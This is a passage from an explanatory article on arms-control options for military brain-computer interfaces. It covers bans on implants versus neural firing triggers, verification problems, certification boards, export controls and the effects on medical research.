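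One version of the idea would ban invasive military BCIs. This would spare soldiers brain surgery and remove the problem of prisoners who cannot hand over their implants, but it is poorly suited to protecting civilians. A reactive gun can work with an EEG cap, and implants generally decode deliberate commands better than caps do. An army allowed to build neural weapons but not use implants might end up with less accurate weapons.

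The other version would forbid BCIs to control weapons directly. This addresses the actual danger, but negotiators would have to decide what "directly" means. A ban on any brain signal in the chain of control would also cover a soldier who only steers a surveillance camera by thought. If the ban covered only firing commands, it might miss a soldier who selects a task that ends in an automatic attack. The most defensible rule would probably be that no brain signal may serve as the order to attack unless the operator confirms it by some other means. A narrower rule could ban only reactive triggers.

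The laser comparison also has a weak point, because an inspector can judge what a laser is for by examining its power and optics. A BCI that steers a drone may differ from one that fires its missile only in software, which an army could change overnight. States might therefore have to rely on each other's word and on investigations after an attack, as they do with many rules of war. One argument for acting early is that no army is known to depend on neural triggers, so armies would lose little by giving them up now. Gielas describes the familiar difficulty that a technology is easiest to regulate before people understand it.

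### Certification and export controls

Gielas also suggests national boards that would certify military BCIs. No such board exists, but armed forces already use the procedures it would use, including legal review, required testing and independent verification. A government could make funding depend on certification and reward certified products with faster approval or easier exports.

A board could be useful if it tested for false activations and missed "stop" commands, measured the time an operator has to cancel, and repeated the tests after each update. The rewards carry risks, since faster approval could weaken the checks that certification is supposed to add, and easier exports would spread the weapons. Gielas relays another proposal, by R. Roland Nadler, Tade Spranger and colleagues, to have patent examiners flag dangerous neurotechnology early. Examiners would need new expertise in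 security and ethics, and a patent application may not include the threshold at which a gun fires.

Export controls are further along. According to Mantellassi and Madziwa, the US Commerce Department has asked industry about controls on BCIs, and the European Union has been working on its own. Governments would have to specify which devices and components the controls cover. Companies already sell EEG headbands to consumers, and a decoder is software that can be emailed abroad, so controls would probably work better on complete military systems, such as a decoder integrated with a weapon, than on electrodes.

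### The risk to medicine

Critics of a broad ban on military BCIs argue that it would be disproportionate, keeping military advances from reaching civilians and delaying help for older people and patients with neurological disorders. The concern is reasonable because DARPA's work produced some of the best-known demonstrations by people with paralysis, and the same electrodes and decoders can help control a wheelchair or a weapon. Export controls carry a similar risk, and Mantellassi and Madziwa urge particular care not to obstruct medical devices.

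The argument is much weaker against a ban on firing commands. No patient needs a BCI that launches missiles, and researchers could keep improving implants, prosthetic limbs and exoskeletons, with military money if necessary. A ban on military implants is harder to defend against this argument because it would need an exception for treating wounded soldiers, and a state could use that exception to implant devices that it later connected to weapons.

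Some medical research might still suffer if armed forces lost interest because they could not use the results to fire weapons. The loss would probably be modest, because armed forces also want BCIs for rehabilitation, monitoring fatigue and steering unarmed machines. Governments worried about this could fund the medical research directly.
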